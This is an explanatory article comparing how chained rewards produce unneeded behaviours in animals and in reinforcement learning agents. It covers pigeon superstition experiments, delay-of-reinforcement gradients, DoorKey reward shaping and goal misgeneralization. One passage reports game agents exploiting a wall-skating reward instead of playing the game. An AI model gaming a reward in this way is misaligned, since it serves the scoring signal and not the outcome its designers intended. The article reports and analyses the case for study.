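# Incidental behaviours learned from chained rewards, in animals and in reinforcement learning agents

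## What are a reward chain and an incidental behaviour?

An incidental behaviour is one that training strengthens although the task does not need it and the trainer did not intend it. For instance, a dog that fetches a ball for biscuits may also learn to spin before letting the ball go. Any training can produce incidental behaviours, but a task with several steps creates more opportunities for them, because the reward arrives well after most of the behaviour it is meant to strengthen. Trainers get round this delay with a reward chain, in which they reward the steps or mark each one with a signal that a reward is coming.

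Two fields have studied chains of this sort. Behaviour analysis is the branch of psychology that studies how a behaviour's consequences change its frequency, and animal trainers use much of its vocabulary. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many RL algorithms started from theories of animal learning, so the two fields share some vocabulary, including the word "reinforcement", but their terms don't match exactly.

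### A rat, a light and a pellet

A hungry rat is in a chamber with a hanging chain and a lever. When the rat pulls the chain, a light comes on above the lever. Pressing the lever drops a food pellet into a cup, but only if the light is on.

The pellet is a reinforcer. *Animal Training Terms & Definitions*, a glossary from the American associations of zoos and of zoo keepers (AZA/AAZK), defines a reinforcer as a change that makes the behaviour just before it more frequent in future. If pellets do not make this rat press more, they are not reinforcers for it, even if the experimenter intended them to be. Food is a primary reinforcer because its power to reinforce does not depend on any other reinforcer.

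The light means nothing to a new rat, but after it has preceded a pellet many times, the rat will pull the chain just to turn it on. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that reinforces behaviour because it has been paired with another reinforcer. A dog trainer's click works the same way. The light is also a discriminative stimulus, a signal in whose presence a given response is rewarded, so it sets the occasion for pressing.

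Pull, light, press, pellet is a behaviour chain, a sequence of responses in which each produces the signal for the next and the last produces the reinforcer. *Chaining* (Weiss and Russo, 2018) instead describes the steps themselves as reinforcing the step before and cueing the step after. It adds that the reinforcer at the end maintains all the earlier responses in the chain. The same pellet can therefore maintain a useless response that has become part of the sequence, along with the useful ones.

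An experimenter can teach the rat its chain in several ways. In backward chaining, the experimenter starts with the last step, letting the rat press for pellets with the light already on, and adds the hanging chain once the rat presses reliably. In forward chaining, the rat first gets a pellet for pulling alone, and later has to pull and press for the same pellet. In whole-task chaining, the learner goes through the full sequence on every attempt, with help at any step it cannot yet manage. Unlike the other two methods, forward chaining for a while gives the rat food for a pull that earns no food in the finished task.

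Teaching a sequence in pieces can make learning much faster. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, calculated the difference for an animal that chooses among *m* behaviours at each of *l* steps and returns to the start after any mistake. Without this teaching, the animal needs at least *m* to the power *l* attempts, or 10,000 for four steps and ten behaviours. With forward or backward chaining, learning time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. These figures come from a model, but published results from macaques and pigeons that learned sequences by forward chaining fit the predicted linear growth.

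If the experimenter disconnects the pellet dispenser, the rat keeps pulling and pressing for a while, then does so less and less. This decline is called extinction, a word trainers also use for withholding the reinforcer.

### An agent, a key and a door

The RL example is DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square behind it. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard version, which gives no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door. Reaching the goal after *t* steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × *t*/*t*max, where *t*max is the step limit, so an agent that uses half the allowed steps gets 0.55. With a limit of 300 steps, ten wasted steps reduce the reward by only 0.03.

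An agent that starts by moving at random may almost never reach the goal and so almost never receive a reward. Researchers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) uses rewards of 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 1 for the goal, plus 0.01 for each square the agent moves closer to its next target. The mazes in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) give 2 for each key or door and 10 at the end.

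At every moment the agent is in some state (where it stands, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the attempt, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

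A simplified version of the task has three decisions (take the key, open the door, step onto the goal). If only the last earns a reward, of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return is 1 from the last decision, 0.9 from the door and 0.81 from the key. Adding the step rewards of 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door raises the return from the key to 0.2 + 0.36 + 0.81, or 1.37.

The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it keeps following its current policy. Suppose an agent holding the key at the closed door opens it 80% of the time and then always reaches the goal, and otherwise wanders off until time runs out. With no step rewards, opening the door has an expected return of 0.9 and wandering off has one of 0, so the value of this state is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state, which is 0.18 for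 opening the door and −0.72 for wandering off. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of RL algorithms, scale their updates by the advantage, making an action more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Some of these methods compute a single advantage for a whole attempt and apply it to every action in it.

All of this assumes that the agent can work out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as estimating the influence of an action on an outcome, and gives an example where the first move alone determines whether the agent gets its reward. After a correct first move, every later action is optimal, but none deserves credit because none can affect the result. The true advantage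 of these later actions is zero, so an exact calculation would neither strengthen nor weaken them. But agents estimate advantages from a limited number of attempts, so an estimate can be above zero by chance.

### Where the two vocabularies meet

The pellet plays the part of the reward at the goal, and the light that of the state in which the agent holds the key. What makes the light reinforcing for the rat resembles what the value function records for the agent. Enquist and colleagues wrote the resemblance out as equations. In their model each state has a conditioned value *w*, which changes whenever the animal moves on to the next state:

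change in *w* = α × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the primary value of the next state (its worth in food, for example), *w*′ is its conditioned value and α is a learning rate. A second rule of the same form adjusts the value of the behaviour that led to that state. Together, the rules move value back through the chain one link at a time. Suppose the pellet is worth 1, α is 0.1 and everything else starts at zero. On the rat's first successful run, pulling turns on a light that has no value yet, so the value of pulling stays at zero. Pressing then brings the pellet, and the value of the light rises to 0.1. On the second run, pulling turns on a light worth 0.1, so the value of pulling rises to 0.01.

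Temporal-difference learning in RL, which corrects each state's value toward the reward and value that come next, does essentially the same. *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* likens it to backward chaining. The comparison is apt, but backward chaining is a teaching order that a trainer may or may not choose, whereas value spreads backward in these models under any order. Enquist and colleagues also derived conditions under which their rule produces close to the best possible behaviour, which shows that such a simple mechanism would be enough but not that rats use it.

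The match is only partial, though, because the rat's light both rewards the pull and prompts the press. In an RL agent with a separate policy and value function, the value function plays only the first role. The policy has to link the state to the next action, and it may rely on the wrong feature of the state. In the corridor task of *Breaking Habits* (2025), positions are numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, with the key at the left end and the door at the right, and the agent always starts at position 2. A well-trained agent reaches position 3 only after it has fetched the key, so it can learn to go right from there regardless of whether it holds the key. If that agent is then started at position 6 without the key, it will still push at the door. A behaviour analyst would say that location has become the discriminative stimulus, when possession of the key should be.

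A reward in RL also differs from a reinforcer, which is anything that strengthens behaviour. The reward is a number that the designer writes into the task, and it remains a reward even if the agent never learns anything from it. A reinforcer can also weaken when an animal has had plenty of it. The AZA/AAZK glossary gives the example of a lion that can drink goats' milk all day and so becomes less likely to come indoors for more. A reward of 0.2 keeps the same value however often the agent receives it, unless the designer has arranged otherwise.

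Extinction is the animal-learning concept that applies least well to reinforcement learning agents. An animal keeps learning throughout its life, so a behaviour that is no longer rewarded can fade. Engineers often stop training an agent and then deploy its fixed policy. After that, repeating a behaviour without reward does not weaken it.

### Three kinds of incidental behaviour

A reinforcer can strengthen a behaviour that it followed by coincidence. Behaviour analysts call this adventitious reinforcement, and the result is often called superstition, after the odd movements that B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 in pigeons that got food regardless of what they did. If our rat turns left just before pulling the chain on a few early trials, it may keep turning left. *Superstition in the Network (2019)* describes an RL case from a game in which the player hands money to a banker and gets a larger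 sum back after a delay. The agent learned to run to the banker and then back to one particular spot to wait for its money, although the payment depended on how much time had passed.

Such coincidences should average out over enough varied experience. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents trained for a team ball game on skates. The agents shared rewards with team-mates, so they often received points for things they had no part in. To average out these coincidences and prevent superstition, the developers enlarged the batch, the amount of experience used for each update. An animal's early coincidences may be harder to average out if the extra movement becomes a link in the chain. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* discusses animals that could lick a water spout and press a lever. Licking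 fell for a while after the lever was removed, although one would expect it to rise because the two activities compete for time. Ardoy and Pellón suggested that the animals may have learned a chain of licking and then pressing. Deliberately trained chains show the same pattern.

More experience does not remove a behaviour that is itself rewarded. The *Roller Champions* developers also wanted their agents to skate on the walls of the arena, so they gave the ball carrier a reward of up to 0.003 for it, depending on height. Scoring a point gave a reward of 2. The agents skated on the walls and stopped playing the game. If the wall reward came at every time step, about 670 steps at the top of the wall were worth as much as a point, and the agents didn't have to beat an opponent to get it. They had learned to collect reward well, and further training could only have made them better at it. The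 problem was that the wall reward did not depend on progress toward winning.

The key-door task has the same weakness when it rewards intermediate steps, a practice known as reward shaping. If the agent could drop the key and earn 0.2 each time it picked it up, five pickups would earn as much as reaching the goal. The mazes in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* prevent this because the agent cannot put a key back down or lock a door again after opening it.

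An incidental behaviour can also be a step that was once useful and no longer is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version of Keys and Chests in which an agent moves through a maze, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and earns a reward only for chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the agent was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys that it had no chests for. Keys had never earned a reward themselves, and the agent had not learned to collect them by coincidence, since it needed them to open chests.

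The learner had no experience of the situation in which the step is useless, and there is some evidence that supplying this experience works. In *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)*, agents collect apples among monsters and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely reached a point where no monsters were left. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on episodes of that length. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for the monsters to run out, removed nearly all of the difference.

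It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent hoards keys because they used to be scarce or because it was rewarded for collecting them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures the difference by rewarding the agent only for chests, but also scoring it against a proxy goal that counts both keys and chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the best route is nearly the same for both goals. The routes differ in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, because an agent that values keys for their own sake makes long detours that delay it from reaching the chests.

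## Does a reward strengthen whatever happened just before it?

The simplest explanation of incidental behaviour is that a reward strengthens whatever the animal was doing when the reward arrived, useful or not. B. F. Skinner tested this idea in 1948 by feeding pigeons on a timer, and other experimenters have argued about his result ever since. The argument matters for trained chains because it concerns which unneeded movements a reward can add. Almost any movement could be added if Skinner was right, but if his critics are right, the likely candidates are the things the species already does around food.

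### Food by the clock

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) reduced pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds, usually every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been noticeable before the regular feeding began.

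Skinner explained these movements with a feedback loop. Suppose the bird happens to be turning its head when the hopper appears. The food makes it a little more likely to turn its head again, and therefore more likely to be doing so when the next food arrives, which strengthens the movement further. Some head turns aren't followed by food, and some food arrives while the bird is doing something else, but on balance the movement gains strength. In this account, food strengthens a movement that comes shortly before it, even if the movement didn't cause the food to arrive.

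The loop continues only if food follows the same movement again before the effect of the first pairing has worn off, so Skinner expected short intervals between feedings to work best. Two seconds after the hopper withdraws, a pigeon is nearly always still beside it, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage, doing anything. Two feedings in a row are therefore more likely to follow the same movement when the interval is short. A long interval also gives the bird more time to repeat the movement without reward, and the resulting extinction cancels the effect of the occasional reward. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although he could extend the interval to two minutes once a bird had acquired its movement.

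Skinner followed one bird for many hours while feeding it once a minute. Its movement began as a sharp turn of the head to the left and grew into a hopping step from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. He then resumed the timed feeding, and the hopping came back. After he extinguished the hopping a second time and resumed the feeding, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never returned to hopping. The change fits his explanation, since the bird may be doing something new when the first food arrives after a break.

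Skinner's report is short. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that it leaves out the number of sessions and how close in time each movement came to the food. The second omission is serious because Skinner's explanation depends entirely on timing.

### What pigeons do between feedings

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons food regardless of what they did. The food came every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in others, and each bird had more than 70 sessions. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, producing a second-by-second record of what each bird did between food deliveries.

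They divided the behaviour into two classes by when it occurred. Interim activities, such as turning, flapping the wings or pecking at the floor, came soon after food and differed from bird to bird. The terminal response was whatever the bird consistently did just before food. On the 12-second schedule, it began 6 to 8 seconds after the last feeding and usually continued until the next one. All four birds on this schedule developed the same terminal response, pecking at the wall around the food opening. With training, each bird also settled into a set order of activities, sometimes skipping one but never doing one out of turn. In the first three sessions, the birds had often repeated an activity or reversed the sequence.

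The terminal response followed the chance of food closely. The irregular schedule happened to contain no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds could not get food until at least 21 seconds. Two birds pecked less at about that time, and one of them briefly went back to turning.

The way pecking took over is hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food followed this behaviour more often than any other. On Skinner's account the behaviour should have grown stronger, but the birds abruptly stopped it and began pecking the wall. Steele describes the clearest case, Bird 49, which had its head in the opening for more than 90% of the last two seconds before food during its first seven sessions. In the eighth session it switched to pecking, which it had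 not done in any earlier session, so earlier coincidences with food could hardly have strengthened the response.

Staddon and Simmelhag thought the pecking was closer to the way Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. Here the signal is the time since the last meal, and pigeons peck when they expect food because pecking is how they eat. In earlier experiments, pigeons pecked at a key that lit up shortly before food, even when each peck cancelled the food. Animals that must exchange tokens for food may likewise begin to treat the tokens as food. Staddon and Simmelhag did not think this explained every case. They thought reinforcement also played a role, by selecting among behaviours that the situation had already prompted.

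They also tried making food depend on a response. Two of the four birds now had to peck a lit key once the 12 seconds were up, and their overall pattern of behaviour changed little. One of them, Bird 31, kept pecking the wall and regularly did so just before it started on the key, even though pecking the wall didn't produce food.

### Movements from the feeding repertoire

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments, most of them with food every 15 seconds, and rarely saw pecking. After eating, their pigeons often circled away from the hopper, then came back and stepped from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. Skinner had described many of the same movements as habits of individual birds, but Timberlake and Lucas saw most of them in nearly every bird. They suspected that Skinner had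 mostly watched early sessions, when behaviour may vary more, and had paid attention to what set each bird apart.

Skinner's own reasoning implies that with a very short interval between rewards, every bird should end up holding its head toward the hopper, so similar behaviour in every bird does not by itself refute him. Timberlake and Lucas provide a better test with their experiments, which tried to change the behaviour with deliberate rewards.

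In one of these, they trained two pigeons to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, and then gave them food regardless of what they did. On Skinner's account, these habits should have persisted because they would have kept coinciding with the food. Both declined rapidly as the usual movements along the wall emerged, although the birds trained to turn continued to move about more than the others. In another experiment, four pigeons went 12 sessions without food, until they stood motionless for nearly the whole session. When the food returned, so did their old movements. Skinner had reported a new movement instead, but in only one bird.

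Timberlake and Lucas also gave birds food for staying near the hopper wall, but this did not consistently increase the time they spent there. Withholding food whenever a bird was near the wall had more effect. All four birds in that experiment still began with the usual movements along the wall, and one never stopped making them. Another soon switched to standing off to the side, and the other two gradually circled more. Consequences did matter, but the birds only switched from one familiar behaviour to another.

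Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular food brings out parts of the pigeon's normal feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings determine which parts. To check this, they moved the hopper to a hole in the middle of the floor. Two of four birds then walked around the centre with their heads down, much as pigeons do when they search the ground for grain. Circling away after a meal also fits this view, because a wild pigeon that has eaten at one spot usually moves on to look for more food nearby. The movements along the wall look somewhat like the begging of young pigeons, but Timberlake and Lucas left their function open. They also objected to the division into interim and terminal behaviour, because the same activity could occur in either part of the interval and because circling is clearly connected with food.

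In *Superstition revisited*, Fernandez and Timberlake (2020) extended this work to male and female pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. Every group showed foraging behaviour typical of its species, and individual birds did not develop habits of their own as Skinner had described.

These replications may not have repeated what Skinner did. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, notes that they concentrated on behaviour after it had settled down. A habit that began by accident might appear in the first sessions and be gone by the twentieth. Timberlake and Lucas partly answer this objection, because their birds were already moving along the wall in the first two sessions. Accidental reinforcement should also have made the birds less alike with training. Timberlake and Lucas had the impression that they became more alike, but did not measure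 this precisely.

### How far back a reward reaches

Skinner's critics argued that food could not be reinforcing the interim activities, because these happen well before it arrives. *Predictable Peckers*, a letter to the Association for Psychological Science's magazine *Observer*, makes this argument. The argument assumes that food affects only what the animal is doing when the food arrives.

Peter Killeen and Ricardo Pellón rejected this assumption in *Adjunctive behaviors are operants* (2013). Adjunctive behaviours are the extra activities that animals take up between scheduled rewards, and an operant is a behaviour controlled by its consequences. According to *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, a 2025 review by Gabriela López-Tolsa and Pellón, Killeen and Pellón argued that food reinforces everything the animal has done since the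 last meal, with a stronger effect on behaviours that occurred closer in time to the food. No other connection between the behaviour and the food is needed.

The curve that describes this decline is the delay-of-reinforcement gradient. Killeen (1994), in *Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement*, writes it as

weight = λe^(−λd)

where *d* is the number of seconds between the response and the reward, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls. If λ is 1/8, a response 2 seconds before food gets 78% of the weight of one that immediately precedes it. At 10 seconds the figure is 29%, and at 15 seconds it is 15%. A pigeon that always turns 10 seconds before food and pecks 2 seconds before it would therefore have its turning strengthened a little over a third as much as its pecking. Killeen adds that a slightly different curve, the hyperbola, would serve about as well.

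Killeen also measured how far back the effect extends in responses instead of seconds. Four pigeons pecked a key for grain, and whether they got it depended on a running average of the pauses between their pecks. The average had to be short in some weeks and long in others. Killeen varied how much the latest pause counted in this average, reasoning that the birds should learn fastest when the average matched their own memory of what they had just done. Three birds learned fastest when the latest pause counted for a quarter of the average, and the fourth when it counted for half. With a quarter, the last response gets 25% of the weight and the three before it get 19%, 14% and 11%. Every reward would then partly strengthen any unneeded movement among the last few responses.

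Most of the evidence that Killeen and Pellón's theory applies to interim activities comes from studies of drinking in rats. A rat that is hungry but not thirsty will drink large amounts if food pellets arrive at intervals and water is available. Because it does most of this drinking early in the interval, researchers long treated the drinking as a side effect of the feeding schedule. López-Tolsa and Pellón describe an experiment in which rats got a pellet every two minutes but had water only during the last 30 seconds of each interval. These rats also came to drink heavily, though less than rats with water in the first 30 seconds. Drinking can therefore develop right before food if water is available only then.

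Experiments with yoked controls test more directly whether food reinforces the drinking. A yoked control receives food at the same moments as a partner animal but has no influence over it. In one experiment, pellets normally came every 90 seconds, but every ten licks of the water spout by the partner brought the next pellet 20 seconds closer, down to a minimum wait of 30 seconds. The partner rats licked about four times as much as their yoked controls, even though both groups licked mainly at the start of the interval.

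López-Tolsa and Pellón found the same ratio in their own experiment, in which a pellet came 30 seconds after the rat's twentieth lick. By the end of training, rats whose licks produced food licked about 40 times a minute, and their controls about 10. Both groups got the same food at the same times, so the schedule alone cannot explain the difference. The food had evidently reinforced licks that happened well before it arrived.

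This supports Killeen and Pellón on the reach of reinforcement, but it gives less support to the idea that accidental pairings with food are enough to strengthen a behaviour. The yoked control rats, whose licks preceded food only by coincidence, hardly developed the heavy drinking. This may be partly because their food had become infrequent, at about one pellet every two minutes.

The letter in Observer makes a related point. Experimenters can keep every pairing of a response with a reward and add free rewards in between, so that food is just as likely without the response. The animals then stop responding reliably, although the number of pairings is unchanged. The letter concludes that a response has to raise the chance of reward, and that closeness in time is not enough. A defender of Killeen and Pellón could reply that the free rewards also strengthen all the animal's other activities,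 which take up its time. López-Tolsa and Pellón do hold that behaviours compete in this way, and they treat a dependable link between response and reward as the sum of many instances in which the two occur close together.

Competition may also explain how drinking could start shortly before food arrives and end up much earlier. López-Tolsa and Pellón gave rats a free pellet every 30 seconds. In the group with longer sessions, the first lick initially came about 22 seconds after a pellet, or 8 seconds before the next one. With training, it moved to about 10 seconds after the pellet. They suggest that food first reinforced licking that happened shortly before it, and that visits to the food tray then pushed the licking earlier. The experiment had only ten rats and found no significant difference between longer and shorter sessions, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

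If the account is correct, something must maintain the licking after the move. With λ at 1/8, a lick 8 seconds before food gets 37% of the full weight, and one 20 seconds before gets 8%. The gradient may be shallower for rats, or the later behaviours may help maintain the earlier ones, as in a chain.

### When an old response survives

Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, found signs of such a chain in three pigeons. The birds first received free food every 15 seconds and developed the usual movements near the hopper. They then had to earn their food by raising their heads into an invisible 3 cm wide sphere near the back of the cage, which none had ever done on its own. A camera system tracked their heads to detect each contact. After this stage, the food became free again.

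For a session or two after this change, the birds kept making the trained response. They then alternated between their two habits for several sessions before combining them. After eating, a bird went toward where the sphere had been, then returned to the hopper wall in time for the next meal. Two birds were doing this consistently when the phase ended, after 20 sessions for one and 33 for the other. The third did so less clearly. Its trips toward the sphere's former location had almost disappeared by the eighteenth session but then partly recovered, which would be unexpected if the habit were simply wearing off.

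Eldridge and colleagues suggest why the old response survived only early in the interval. A bird already at the hopper when the food appears can eat more before it is withdrawn, so being there at the end brings a real reward. Nothing comparable determines what the bird does just after a meal, which leaves room for a response it learned earlier. The food that follows the hopper-wall behaviour could then maintain both parts of the sequence, just as food at the end of a trained chain maintains the earlier links. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, had already reported a similar effect in people pressing two buttons. When Eldridge and colleagues stopped the food, the sequence broke into its two parts before both died out, as also happens with trained chains.

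The experiment used only three pigeons, but each served as its own comparison, because none had made trips toward the sphere when food was free the first time. The finding also fits Timberlake and Lucas's experiment, in which birds that had learned to turn later kept moving about. It is less clear why the birds that had learned to peck did not also keep pecking.

Food-seeking instincts are a less obvious explanation when the reward is a number on a counter. In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) gave 20 students points every 30 or 60 seconds, or at irregular intervals with the same averages, regardless of what they did. A red lamp and a buzzer accompanied each point. Three students developed persistent superstitious behaviour, while the other 17 formed no lasting habit even though their points also coincided with whatever they were doing. Coincidence can thus be enough to produce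 a lasting habit in some people. But students may also form theories about what earns the points, so they are a poor guide to how pigeons learn.

### What both sides accept

Both sides now accept that an animal's species and surroundings strongly influence which behaviours appear around food and in roughly what order. López-Tolsa and Pellón cite Timberlake and Lucas for the point that a reinforcer strengthens only the responses it suits. Both sides also accept that consequences can change these behaviours. Timberlake and Lucas reduced the movements along the wall in three of four birds by withholding food.

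Researchers still disagree about what produces the behaviours and keeps them going. Fernandez and Timberlake hold that frequent food in a suitable setting is enough to produce them. López-Tolsa and Pellón hold that food also reinforces them because they happen close in time to it. The evidence so far gives little support to Skinner's broader view that a few coincidences with reward can make almost any movement persist. The case is stronger for two kinds of unneeded behaviour: those the animal already tends to show when it expects food, such as Bird 31's pecking at the wall, and those that somebody once rewarded.

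## How do unneeded steps get into a trained chain?

In a trained chain, unlike when food comes on a timer, the learner must make the correct response to get the reward. Anything it regularly does just before the correct response therefore also comes shortly before the reward. The reward then strengthens both the correct response and the earlier one, even if the earlier one was irrelevant or wrong.

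Trainers know this problem from dogs that jump up at people. The Pet Professional Guild's *Beware of the Behavior Chain* describes a dog that jumps, is asked to sit, and gets a treat for sitting. The owner means to reward only the sit, but the dog learns to jump and then sit to get a treat. The Guild warns that a dog taught like this will probably jump more and will not learn to sit without jumping first. The same thing can happen on walks when a dog pulls on the leash, the owner stops and calls it back into position, and the dog returns for a treat before pulling ahead again. This account is based on a trainer's observation rather than an experiment.

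However, if the owner asks the dog to sit only after it jumps, jumping produces the cue for sitting, much as pulling the hanging chain turned on the rat's light. The owner has unintentionally made jumping a working part of the chain, so this example can't show whether a response that has no effect can also get into a chain.

### A button that never paid

Catania and Cutts gave their subjects two buttons. Presses on one were rewarded on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, in which a reward became available at unpredictable moments and stayed available until the next press. Presses on the other button were never rewarded, but many subjects kept pressing it. Catania and Cutts attributed this to timing, since a press on that button was often followed by a rewarded press on the first.

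The schedule itself encourages this pattern. Suppose a reward is equally likely to become available at any moment. If *t* seconds have passed since the last press on the paid button, the chance that a reward is waiting is

chance = 1 − e^(−*t*/30)

Someone who presses the rewarded button three times a second has about a 1% chance of a reward on each press, but after three seconds on the unrewarded button, the chance on the first press back is nearly 10%. Sitting still for three seconds would raise the chance just as much. The person also loses little by switching, because a reward that becomes available in the meantime is still there afterwards.

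In *Intermittent consequences and problem solving* (Heltzer and Vyse, 1994), most of the subjects, who were college students working for points, wrongly concluded that the button that earned points worked only after a certain number of presses on the other one.

Catania and Cutts then added a changeover delay, a rule that no press could earn a reward until a set time after the subject switched buttons, so the first press after switching back from the unrewarded button could no longer earn one. If a student kept pressing during the delay, several presses on the rewarded button also came between the last press on the unrewarded button and the reward. By Killeen's estimate for pigeons, a press on the unrewarded button would get 19% of the weight if it came just before the rewarded press, but only 3% if six other presses came in between.

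The delay reduced or eliminated pressing on the unrewarded button. Later summaries often overstate this effect. Heltzer and Vyse write that the delay eliminated the pressing, as does *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022). Catania and Cutts also tested other subjects with the delay in force from the start of the session, and some of these still developed complex superstitions. One possible reason is that a routine can grow long enough to span the delay, for example a few presses on the unrewarded button followed by a fixed number on the rewarded one.

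Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that calling the unneeded presses superstitious presumes that reinforcement caused them. Rewarding one response might on its own produce similar ones, and the two buttons required much the same movement. The effect of the changeover delay is evidence against this objection, but it is not decisive. The delay separated the unneeded presses from the reward, which should weaken them if reinforcement maintained them. But the delay also meant that a student could earn nothing for a while after each switch. Some students may have stopped switching for that reason, even if reinforcement had not maintained the unneeded presses.

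The delay nevertheless became a common precaution in experiments on choice. *Effects of the Changeover Delay on Interchangeover Responding in Concurrent Schedules* (Bosch, 1983) notes that researchers assumed they needed the delay to reduce superstitious switching and keep the two alternatives independent.

A similar rule worked on a chain in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, a study of pigeons. The birds had to complete an initial part of each trial before the final part began, and three of them tended to choose the key on one particular side in test trials. The experimenters suspected that this preference came from useless pecking at an unlit side key during the initial part, so they delayed the final part for as long as a bird kept pecking at either side key. The useless pecking gradually stopped, the side preference weakened, and neither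 came back when the experimenters lifted the rule. An unneeded response early in the chain had apparently been distorting a later choice.

These responses seem to last better than habits maintained only by free food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe experiments in which pigeons first pecked a key for food and then got the food free at similar intervals. Pecking often fell to nearly zero, even though it had come immediately before food throughout training. With two buttons, the subject still has to press the rewarded one, so if a press on the other button regularly comes first, the reward still follows soon after it. This may explain the difference, but none of these experiments compared the two situations directly.

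### How much credit earlier responses receive

The reward also strengthens responses earlier in a sequence. Catania (1971), in *Reinforcement schedules*, measured this effect by giving pigeons food for completing a set number of pecks, either all on one key or in a particular order on two keys. Suppose a bird has to peck the right key four times, and the experimenter then requires the first of the four pecks to be on the left key. The bird pecks as much as before in total, but some of its pecks move to the left key. The proportion that moves shows how much the first peck in the sequence contributed to the rate of pecking.

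Catania found that each peck before the last made its own contribution, which depended on how long before the food the peck occurred. A response several places back therefore gets a small share of value directly from the food, without value first having to pass down the chain link by link, as it does in the model by Enquist and colleagues. Catania's pecks were all required, so we can only infer that unneeded responses get a share in the same way, but the two-button experiment makes that inference reasonable.

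A follow-up experiment, whose abstract appears on the website Behaviorist Book Club, found that a later reward strengthened a response only if no other reward came in between. If an animal gets food after every step of a chain, only the first piece of food can directly strengthen a stray movement made during the first step. If the food comes only at the end, it still strengthens that movement, but less because of the delay. Rewarding every step therefore prevents each reward from directly strengthening movements made in earlier steps, but it also creates more chances for a stray movement to come just before a reward.

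Rats show the same decline with distance from the reward. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients in SHR and WKY* measured how likely a response was to reappear before the next reward, using eight rats from each of two strains. For one strain, the fitted probability was about 62% for a response made at the moment of reward. It was lower for earlier responses but levelled off above zero. Some responses reappear simply because the animal makes them often, so a response's return after a reward doesn't prove that the reward strengthened it.

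A slow trainer makes unneeded steps more likely. *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* argues that a reward keeps its power during a delay, but the animal is more likely to have moved on to another behaviour by the time the reward arrives, and the reward strengthens that behaviour instead. If a dog sits and then barks for three seconds while its owner finds a biscuit, the biscuit may strengthen barking more than sitting.

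### When a routine becomes useful

An unneeded response can also become useful. Nevin and Berryman (1963) studied pigeons that had to wait before a peck would produce food, and the birds developed their own routines during the wait. The task did not require these routines, since a bird could have stood still. But a routine that lasts about as long as the wait keeps the bird from pecking too soon, so it can help the bird earn food.

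This makes the routine different from the presses on the unpaid button, which did nothing for the student. If the experimenter prevented the routine, the bird might peck too early and lose food until it found another way to time the pause. A changeover delay is also a required wait, so it might encourage similar routines, which could also explain the complex superstitions in people who had the delay from the start.

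### Where each teaching order leaves room for extras

A trainer who builds a longer chain chooses which steps to teach first and when to give the reward. For a chain with four steps, A, B, C and D, the forward chaining procedure in *An Assessment of the Efficiency of and Child Preference for Forward and Backward Chaining* (Slocum and Tiger, 2011) would start with A alone, and the backward chaining procedure with D alone. Both require one more step at each later stage.

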